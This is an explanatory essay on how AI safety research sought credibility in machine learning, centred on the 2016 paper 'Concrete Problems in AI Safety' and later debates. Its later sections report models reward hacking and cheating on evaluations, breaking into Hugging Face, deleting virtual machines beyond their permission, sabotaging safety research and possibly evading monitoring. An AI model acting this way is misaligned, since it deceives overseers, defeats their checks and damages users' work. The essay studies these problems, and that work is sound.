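# Making AI safety respectable in machine learning through publishable research

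## Why AI safety lacked standing in machine learning

AI safety is research aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. Some of the people who work on it worry most about a catastrophe in which AI systems far more capable than today's escape human control. Around 2015 this worry had almost no standing in machine learning, so a number of them began to choose research projects partly because others in the field would publish, cite and respect the results. They hoped that respect for the papers would carry over to the worry behind them. Supporters of this credibility strategy think it can bring able people and money to a neglected problem. Critics think it steers research towards whatever is easy to publish, or hides the real concern behind a tamer one.

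Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. An example would be an AI system that took over power grids and factories and that nobody could ever switch off. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. For example, a hospital program told to shorten the waiting list should get patients treated sooner, not delete their names. Some writers use the word more broadly, to mean making AI serve human values as a whole. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those it learned in, as when a car's vision software trained on sunny streets still recognises a pedestrian in snow. Interpretability is the effort to explain in human terms how a system reaches its outputs, for example whether a program that detects pneumonia is responding to the lung or to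 a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray.

### How a researcher earns standing

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. The mainstream ones are NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR, and a paper at one of them carries about as much weight as an article in a leading journal does in other sciences. Authors submit a short paper by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers from the field score it, normally without knowing who wrote it, and the authors can reply. A more senior researcher then recommends acceptance or rejection, and most submissions are rejected.

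Anonymous review protects unknown authors from snobbery but doesn't help unfamiliar subjects. Reviewers have a stack of papers and a few weeks, so they need a quick way to tell whether a paper has achieved anything. Often they rely on a benchmark, a shared dataset or task with an agreed score, to see whether a new method beats the old ones. In 2012 a Toronto team used a neural network to win ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin, and the result probably did more than any argument to persuade people who doubted neural networks. A theorem can also show that a paper has achieved something. After publication, citations show how many other researchers have found a use for the paper, and hiring committees look at the count.

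Funding and peer review also affect doctoral students through their supervisors. A supervisor approves the thesis topic, often pays the student out of a research grant, and later writes the letters that help the student get a job. Sensible supervisors hesitate over a topic that they cannot judge, that no grant covers and on which reviewers will probably reject papers. An idea can therefore fail without anyone being hostile to it, simply because it lacks a dataset, a score or a proof.

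### The worry before 2015

The idea that machines might outgrow human control is older than machine learning's success. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than people designs one cleverer still, and so on. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts the start of organised work in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its first stated mission was to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early paper on the subject in 2003, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he ran at Oxford, dates from 2005. Both institutes had close ties to transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits.

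Holden Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, laid out MIRI's argument before attacking it. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and donors kept asking him about MIRI. As he described the argument, somebody may build a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way within 20 to 100 years. The machine will probably have a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and will act to make that number as high as it can. Humans will be unable to stop it. What people value is a tiny part of what a utility function could reward, so unless the makers take great care, the machine will remake the world in a way that leaves no room for people. Somebody therefore has to work out the theory of a "Friendly" utility function before anyone builds the machine.

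Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its fullest form, and GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) quotes the core of it. Bostrom claimed that great intelligence can go with almost any final goal, including a silly one, and that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and remove whatever might interfere. His best-known example combines the two claims. An AI in charge of a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. GiveWell's staff explained that the AI is pursuing exactly the goal it has and that the goal is flawed, because readers commonly assume the AI has misunderstood what people wanted.

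### Why it looked fringe

GiveWell (2010) already thought it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, was one of the few senior figures who shared the worry. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records his account of why his colleagues ignored it. Russell said that for years the idea had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community whose members usually lacked strong technical credentials. Many researchers heard it as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Those who might have been curious had more immediate problems to work on, and would have had to take time from them to consider a remote risk. After running a workshop in the late 1990s on the long-term effects of AI, Russell had the impression that most people in the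 field did not want to discuss the matter.

The point about credentials was accurate. Yudkowsky was self-taught and Bostrom was a philosopher. MIRI's staff knew that this hurt them, as their interview with Karnofsky (2011) shows. Two of them, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were trying to place the group's ideas in academic journals wherever they might fit, and said they were doing so to raise its prestige. Karnofsky told them that he saw little in their record that was impressive, and that their publications were in philosophy, which he thought of doubtful relevance. He suggested that a group with real insight into intelligence ought to be able to prove it on something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. They replied that general knowledge about building intelligent machines could be dangerous to release. So the credibility strategy already faced a known trade-off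 by 2011, because the work most likely to impress machine learning researchers might also speed up the development MIRI feared.

Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of any technical framework for studying AI safety rigorously. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that MIRI's plan amounted to the world's largest bet on a complex theory that nobody could first test by experiment. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if a hundred of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the proof that a machine was Friendly. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography, where researchers have studied provable security for decades and still discover that a proof was wrong or proved the wrong thing.

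The feared behaviour might not appear in any system available for testing, so more effort alone might not have exposed it. Karnofsky explained this in a 2016 post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward. DeepMind's Atari player, for example, takes the game's score as its reward. A far more capable program, working in the real world, might find that it could collect the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from repairing the sensor. A weaker version would never discover this strategy and would pass every test. In 2015 nobody had a program capable enough to show the problem, so people worried about it could not have supplied the results a reviewer might ask for.

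### The sceptics' reasons

Machine learning researchers had arguments against taking AI safety seriously, though they often put them as jokes. The most quoted is from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Fortune (2016) reported the short version, from a conference in San Francisco: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

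He had given his reasons a year earlier, in an interview now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might one day be a grave problem but which nobody can work on productively now. He saw no realistic path from existing software to machines that "turn evil", and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that machine translation programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He thought job losses from automation were a more serious worry.

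The translation example is now out of date, but it was a fair description of the software of the day. The talk of evil and sentience is a weaker part of the case, since Bostrom's paperclip machine would be dangerous without either. Russell had complained that many critics rebutted a story about malevolent, conscious machines and ignored the real argument, and GiveWell's staff agreed with him after looking at some length for good counter-arguments. That reply doesn't answer Ng's point about timing. GiveWell conceded in the same overview that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, and that early work might prove redundant once the danger was near enough to study properly. It responded that a research field takes years to build and that the date was uncertain. In a survey Bostrom helped run, many AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to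 do most human jobs within ten years. GiveWell had not vetted those estimates and put limited weight on them.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was a milder sceptic. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. He worried more about computer viruses and privacy. He said that criminals have good reason to write better viruses, while researchers have little reason to build an AI that threatens society. He could still imagine an accident in the very long run, involving a system so sophisticated that nobody understood what it was doing, and he believed the question deserved at least a little thought.

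Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University doubted on technical grounds that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself without limit. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he gave the example of CALO, a learning assistant funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. CALO could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. Several researchers from the project went on to develop Apple's Siri. But Dietterich was also working on giving machines a model of their own competence, so that they could avoid situations too complex for them, and he said the field treated some safety research as legitimate. Safety in the everyday sense already had a modest place in AI, but most researchers would not extend it to the risk of human extinction.

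The profession had examined the question collectively once, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported on the panel in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, and AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Mitchell, Dietterich and Ng among the participants. One subgroup recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but its members also saw value in research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. According to Russell, the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too far off to matter yet. Dietterich recalled an interesting meeting with few concrete results.

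It is hard to say how many researchers had considered the argument and rejected it. Early in 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers whom they did not already know well for a conversation, and made a point of approaching likely critics. They spoke to 25, about three-quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior people in private laboratories. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and Karnofsky noted that most of the researchers had not spent much time on the subject. The sample leans towards the friendly, since a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk had reason to be polite to a foundation that was planning to give money away. Still, the conversations suggest that, behind the visible ridicule, most of the field had never had a professional reason to think about the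 question.

### A doctoral student's prospects in 2015

In 2015, a student who wanted to write a machine learning thesis on keeping very advanced AI under control might have asked Russell to supervise it, but had few others to ask. Karnofsky observed that few people at the organisations concerned with AI risk had substantial experience of mainstream machine learning. The organisations were also tiny. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about $1 million. Neither was a machine learning laboratory, and MIRI's research leaned on formal logic and philosophy. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had one employee in September 2013 and was still applying for grants to hire full-time staff, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2013).

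Without the framework Russell had described, finished work would have had trouble finding reviewers who knew how to judge it. Russell proposed taking about a dozen researchers away for a week or two to draft one, then allowing a few years to publish it and get some useful technical results. He didn't expect much money before then from the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the two American agencies that paid for much academic AI research, and considered funding from either "conceivable but unlikely". Dietterich likewise observed that funding agencies cared more about making AI systems capable than about making them safe. This left a student stuck, because grants depended on a body of results, and somebody would have to pay the people who produced them.

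The first substantial break in the circle came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Future of Life Institute, which had just held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico, invited proposals, and GiveWell reported more than 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. This response partly supports Dietterich's prediction that grants would draw academics in. But the call also covered law, labour-market forecasting and autonomous weapons, and applying was not evidence that an applicant feared extinction.

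A student without such a grant had a practical alternative, which was to find a topic that a supervisor would approve as ordinary machine learning research. GiveWell's advisers Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, had suggested several, including programs that detect when their predictions are likely to be wrong, programs whose decisions people can understand, and programs that still work reliably when the context changes. Both men later co-wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

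## How the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the worry

Amodei and Steinhardt wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Paul Christiano of Berkeley, John Schulman of OpenAI, and Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, where Amodei also worked at the time. They reviewed existing research on how machine learning systems go wrong and suggested experiments to fill the gaps, but ran none themselves. The paper is the model case of reframing, which means restating a worry about future, very capable AI as a problem that present machine learning systems already have.

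### Accidents instead of superintelligence

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents. It defines an accident as a case in which a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and deploys a system for it that produces harmful and unexpected results. The definition applies however capable the system is, so it would cover both Bostrom's paperclip factory and dictation software that garbles a Scottish patient's symptoms. It excludes deliberate misuse and harm that a company foresees and accepts.

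"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions superintelligence in its introduction, citing Bostrom's book, and then sets it aside. The paper argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to speculative and imprecise discussion. Near the end, it lists the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community". It describes MIRI's work as more philosophical than its own approach and notes that that work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

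Amodei and his colleagues were closer to these futurists than the heading suggests. They thanked Karnofsky and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for discussions, and Christiano had a grant from the Future of Life Institute programme that Musk had paid for. The older worry also appears in the technical text. They discussed "wireheading", their term for the kind of reward tampering that Karnofsky described, and found it especially concerning where a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Anyone who had read Bostrom would recognise the argument, though a conference reviewer could take it as a remark about the design of reinforcement learning systems.

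### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted its five problems by where in the design process the mistake occurs, and illustrated each with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

A designer may write down the wrong objective function, the formula that the system tries to maximise, and then even a perfect learner would do harm. One result is negative side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way and its objective covers only the cleaning. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in a building that a robot ought to leave alone.

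Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version measures the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state *s*ᵢ and its starting state *s*₀, and subtracts it from the reward. A robot with this penalty would resist every change, including those that people made. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. This comparison fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly stopping could be dangerous.

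Reward hacking also starts from a wrong objective, one with an easy solution that satisfies it literally but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess can shut its eyes. If the designer notices that a robot that cleans well also uses a lot of bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" connected this with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

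Sometimes the designer can tell good results from bad, but it is impractical to check them all. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. The cleaning robot in its example should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones. It could get every case right by asking the people in the office about every object, but nobody would want a robot that asked so often. The paper proposed testing whether a program that sees its reward in only 10 percent of practice runs could learn nearly as fast as one that always sees it.

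The remaining two problems arise even with the right objective, because the system has learned from too little data or from the wrong kind. Safe exploration concerns harm that a system does while trying things out. The robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift occurs when a system works in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A robot that learned its job on factory floors may use dangerously harsh chemicals in an office. A robust robot would still do well there, or at least recognise that it was doing badly and ask for help.

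The proposed experiments needed little beyond existing software. To study side effects, a student could build a toy room, scatter vases in a different pattern each time, and test whether a program learns to avoid them without being specifically instructed to. To study distributional shift, the student could train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether its confidence matches its accuracy on noisy or accented speech. Either would make an ordinary thesis project and could be done without discussing human extinction.

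### Why the authors wrote it this way

The announcements of June 22, 2016 addressed different readers. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) complained that most previous discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and called for grounding it in real machine learning research. He described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems, and did not mention superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on Open Philanthropy's site, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone judging whether people could reduce the potential risks from advanced AI. He called it a sample of the research his organisation would be most excited to fund in that cause, and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google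 Brain*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, Krakovna (2016) considered the problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. An engineer who read Google's post could reasonably have concluded that the research was about making products reliable, while a donor who read Karnofsky's could have concluded that it was about preventing a catastrophe.

Amodei gave his own reasons that August in a podcast interview, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but their scenarios gave researchers nothing to test. The machine learning literature on safety consisted of scattered papers on particular applications. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between the two. He described his disagreement with the AI safety community as "more tactical" than a dispute over whether extreme scenarios could happen. In his view, Bostrom's scenarios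 were what the same five problems would look like in a system more powerful than people. If he was right, the paper restated the original worry on a smaller scale.

In Wiblin's *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Amodei recalled that machine learning researchers largely took AI safety to be about machines that malevolently rise up, or worried that discussing it would feed that fear. He called this "a silly state of affairs". Many of his colleagues at OpenAI cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet, and he said he was trying to change their minds with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and its follow-up. He described an "explicit strategy" of finding problems that exist in present systems and will continue in future ones, so that researchers could start on the easy versions and update their methods as the systems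 improved.

At least one of the six authors, Amodei, wanted to change how the field saw AI safety, and said so publicly within about a year. He wanted researchers to accept it as a subject they could work on, though he put more emphasis on the feedback that experiments provide. The further hope that respect for published papers would carry over to the fear of extinction appears in neither his remarks nor the announcements. The stronger claim, that the paper was planned to win respect for concern about existential risk, is a later interpretation. It fits the authors' connections and careful wording, but it remains an inference, and Amodei spoke only for himself.

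Amodei told Conn's listeners that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had been received better than he expected. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought such critics had been put off by vagueness about how anyone would work on the problem. Etzioni's praise shows that a sceptic could approve of the five problems, but not that he had come to share the larger worry. Amodei told Wiblin that some colleagues, by contrast, accepted the follow-up paper as machine learning but couldn't see what it had to do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. He granted that they might turn out to be right, and said he would be content with that, since it would mean nobody could have done useful safety work so early anyway.

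### The five problems since 2016

Amodei and Christiano, who both worked on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", helped to start research on scalable oversight, which became a large field. In 2017 they and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way for a program to learn a goal from human judgements. As Amodei explained to Wiblin, the program begins by acting at random and now and then shows a person two video clips of its behaviour. The person picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the program treats the predictions as its reward. As the program improves, the person compares clips with subtler differences. AI companies later used the same basic method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train ChatGPT and its rivals.

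Commercial value probably contributed as much to that growth as concern for safety did. Amodei and colleagues had expected better oversight methods to help reinforcement learning regardless of their relevance to safety. The method has not solved the problem, either. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, Rogero (2026) notes that programs that write software are beginning to outpace the tools for checking their work.

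Distributional shift is also a large area, but statisticians and machine learning researchers were working on it long before 2016, and companies had their own reasons to care. Amodei's examples came from real products, such as speech recognisers that worked for American speakers but failed on other accents. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system, grew alongside it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described safe exploration as already "arguably the most studied" of the five problems in 2016, so the paper deserves little credit for that field's existence. Safe exploration remained a specialised subject within reinforcement learning and robotics. Chatbots needed it less at first because they learn mainly from stored text, where a wrong guess does no damage.

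Research on side effects stayed small, and much of it used toy environments, but the problem has turned up in commercial systems. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document that accompanied the 2026 model, that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In one internal case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them under the names given, deleted work on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that some of it might be lost. This differs from the vase example because the model misjudged its permission and didn't merely ignore something in its way, but the damage still fell on things outside the task.

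Reward hacking has become the most conspicuous of the paper's five problems. In 2016 the examples were mostly curiosities. The best-known one came soon after the paper, when OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The boat circled a lagoon full of targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in a product that millions of people use. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. In Rogero's summary of the explanation, OpenAI had rewarded a "Nerdy" style of writing, the reward happened to favour mentions of such creatures, and later models learned from the output of earlier ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the same kind of feedback loop in advertising software, where popular advertisements get larger type and so become more popular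 still.

More serious cases involve AI models that cheat on tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them programming tasks and scores the results automatically. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models could state that users would not want this. In one METR test that Rogero reproduces, models cheated in 80 percent of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" did not change the figure.

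By the following summer, cheating was frequent enough to spoil METR's measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it left out the affected attempts. METR considered none of these figures robust, and cautioned that the wording of its tasks might affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, which makes a result unflattering to its model easier to believe.

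Rogero found mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often, but concluded that they do it in more sophisticated ways. He cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. He also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The Anthropic result is the most relevant to Amodei's claim of continuity, because it links a fault in ordinary training to the behaviour that people worried about existential risk had feared.

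"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" chose at least one problem well. In 2016 it predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex, though it was written with far weaker systems in mind than those of 2026. It also suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would expose a cheating agent, and warned that a capable enough agent might notice the trap and avoid it. METR now has a similar concern, that a future model with fewer visible faults may simply have learned to evade monitoring. But Rogero reports no remedy that holds up as models improve, so the paper's ten years of relevance are weak evidence that the research it encouraged has made anyone safer.

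### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, thought the cleaning robot example had led its creators to focus on the wrong things. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal crashes, because companies that gather driving data on public roads are in effect letting their software explore there. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman whom its software had failed to identify as a pedestrian. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers could check on drivers but rarely did. American crash investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system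 but relied on it too much to be ready to do so. Both cars had a safeguard that a technical paper might have recommended, a human who could take over, but in both cases people failed to use it.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was a Netflix contest to improve its recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of subscribers' private records. They argued that researchers shouldn't assume designers mean well, because a company may knowingly choose an objective that serves it at other people's expense. Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million. Privacy law kept patient records from the developers, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. In 2018 a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on results that included only four lung cancer patients, which were too few for Watson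 to adjust its advice.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, test their categories against real failures, and consult the people a system affects. Amodei had complained that Bostrom's scenarios were too far from anything testable, and Raji and Dobbe made a similar complaint about his robot example. Dobbe returned to the theme in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

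Part of the criticism concerns matters that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had openly set aside. The paper strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy, but said it dealt with a different class of problem. Exposing subscribers' records to improve a product is not an accident in the paper's sense if the company accepts the risk. Watson arguably supports the paper's list, since its developers had to rely on an easier-to-obtain substitute for the information that mattered, a problem the paper had warned about. Raji and Dobbe acknowledged that the existing vocabulary captures a range of real failures. They picked their cases by hand and did not examine reward hacking, for which the later evidence is strongest.

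The car crashes are harder to answer, because they were clearly accidents and preventing them would have taken more than better software. The events before the Hugging Face attack support the same point. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months before a crash revealed it. The company revoked their access, patched the holes and continued training, and within days the models had found another way in.

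## The case for winning credibility through publication

Supporters of the credibility strategy value a safety paper partly for the people it draws into the subject and what those people may do years later, so they can think a paper was worth writing even if it made nobody safer. Their case therefore depends on a chain of events leading from one publishable problem to a profession that takes the danger seriously.

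### From a paper to a profession

Suppose a researcher fears that a powerful AI system will meet a situation unlike anything in its training and act with misplaced confidence. A conference reviewer can't judge that fear, but the researcher can build a test in which software trained on photographs of animals is also shown pictures of machinery, and score it on how many of the machinery pictures it flags. Other researchers can then compete for the best score, and mainstream conferences accept some of their papers. A supervisor who would have turned down a thesis on superintelligence lets a student work on this problem because it has a benchmark and somewhere to publish. Successful papers help the supervisor win a grant, which pays for more students, and a few of those students become professors with students of their own.

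Only the researcher who built the test has had to worry about extinction in this story. Supporters expect the main benefit later, when AI systems begin to behave in plainly dangerous ways. By then the field would include people with tested methods and enough standing for their colleagues to listen to them. Without the earlier papers, researchers would see the same warning signs having never worked on the problem, and they would be used to laughing at people who did.

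This strategy can fail in several ways. The students might have gone into safety research anyway, and a professor who built a career studying how models handle unusual photographs may see no connection between that work and a runaway AI system. Supporters have mostly argued that such failures are less likely, or less harmful, than they seem.

### "Pragmatic AI Safety"

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made this case in detail in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a 2022 series of posts. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and had gone into AI to reduce existential risk. According to the series, before moving to safety he spent a week on general AI research to earn the freedom to choose his own topics, and in that week he created GELU, a component of neural networks.

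Hendrycks and Woodside noted that machine learning researchers had worked out how to colour black-and-white photographs, predict how proteins fold and beat people at poker while relying on "broken" processes such as conferences and citation counts. They thought the habits behind these successes would work on many safety problems too.

Hendrycks and Woodside put particular weight on defining a problem by a metric, which lets researchers notice small improvements and build on them. They distrusted metrics that depend heavily on human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They also recommended replacing a distant goal with a "microcosm", a smaller problem that resembles it. ImageNet was such a microcosm for deep learning. Researchers with little interest in the subjects of its photographs spent years on it because techniques that did well there often worked on speech and text too.

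Success on a safety benchmark is worth little unless it carries over to more dangerous systems. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that some microcosms, such as certain toy grid worlds, leave out too much. This is a weakness in the strategy because a bad microcosm can be just as publishable as a good one.

Once a problem has a score, many people can work on it in parallel without first agreeing about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that few people could join older, more theoretical safety work, by contrast, because its practitioners were still unsure what to work on. The field needs many researchers because each one works slowly. Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that a typical doctoral student at a top university leads two papers at leading conferences in five or six years. Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2 percent to be related to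 safety, while he and Woodside wanted more than 30 percent.

Hendrycks and Woodside also saw value in having to convince anonymous reviewers. Computer scientists rarely criticise one another's work openly, so a young researcher may hear frank objections only from reviewers. They acknowledged that reviewers' judgement is unreliable. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review a tenth of the submissions. Each committee rejected 57 percent of the papers that the other accepted, compared with the 77.5 percent expected from random decisions. Hendrycks and Woodside still thought that researchers do better work when they expect a review. The experiment weakens the idea that an accepted paper must be good, but it matters less for the credibility strategy, because supervisors and hiring committees reward accepted papers anyway.

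Hendrycks and Woodside cared about standing in the field because they expected experiments on the most advanced systems to become so expensive that very few people would direct them. Most top researchers had little sympathy for safety, and money alone would not win them over, since many had chosen their careers because the problems interested them. These researchers were optimistic about technology and tended to dismiss warnings from people who had contributed little to the field. Hendrycks and Woodside advised anyone who wanted to be heard to keep a high "contribution to complaint ratio", with contributions that machine learning researchers would recognise. By their account, talk of superintelligence still drew derision in 2022, while "safety" was becoming more acceptable because it was associated with reliability and adversarial robustness. They based this mainly on Hendrycks's personal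 experience, so it is only an informed impression.

Their best argument for building a field is that methods quickly go out of date. Deep learning replaced most earlier techniques for recognising images and speech. Someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but could have created a lasting dataset or trained researchers who would be professors by then. On this view, work that drew people into the field was likely to be more useful than developing early methods.

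Hendrycks and Woodside applied the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. They thought safety researchers had concentrated on it too heavily, and warned that a new approach might make its methods obsolete. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training the most capable models, as the reward hacking of 2025 and 2026 shows. Their specific advice now looks mistaken, though that rather supports their general point that it is hard to pick methods in advance.

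Hendrycks and Woodside wanted the field to be ready for a crisis. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". A government or company frightened by an AI accident would look for remedies that researchers had already tried. Hendrycks and Woodside thought such remedies would take years to develop and test, so researchers could not safely wait for an accident before starting.

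### Growing a field without speeding up AI

A recruitment drive could backfire if the recruits mostly made AI more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside called this side effect a "capabilities externality". One safety researcher who slightly improves AI systems in general may do little harm, but thousands doing the same could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

The two authors illustrated the problem with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike the training data. They compared image classifiers on this task and on ImageNet accuracy. More accurate classifiers tended to notice more anomalies, so a researcher could report progress in safety just by building a better classifier. But if the trend continued, even a classifier that made no mistakes on ImageNet would score only about 88 percent on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50. Improving further would require research on anomaly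 detection itself.

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted anyone who claimed a safety gain to show with measurements that it did not come from a general improvement. They thought this was possible because most research on adversarial robustness had not made classifiers more accurate. They recommended "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", which Hendrycks had co-written, as a companion list of research topics.

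They also warned that a line of research with only an indirect connection to existential risk may drift from its purpose, particularly if the people doing it never shared the original worry. They wanted researchers and grantmakers who did share it to stay involved and keep the work relevant. Their proposal therefore demands more than encouraging safety papers, because the newcomers' work has to remain useful after the founders have become a minority.

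### Why Open Philanthropy backed established academics

In 2016, Open Philanthropy explained why it was entering the field. It wanted top AI and machine learning researchers to take leading roles in thinking about the risks, and saw that their profession gave them little incentive to do so. A foundation could supply some of that incentive and wait for the results, since a field takes a long time to build. Open Philanthropy also estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

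Open Philanthropy feared that if it promoted a line of research without the advice and support of established researchers, people might take all work on AI risk less seriously. It also feared that concentrating on publicity might encourage exaggerated reporting and premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to any discussion of risk. Paying respected scientists to study technical problems avoided much of these risks.

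Open Philanthropy hoped that the research would directly reduce the risk of accidents. It also argued that work on present problems could build the community of people who would deal with later ones, and that this community would be difficult to build without concrete problems to work on. Growing the field could be useful even if the first results were not. But Open Philanthropy thought it would recruit best by supporting good and plausibly useful work, so it always cared about the content of the papers.

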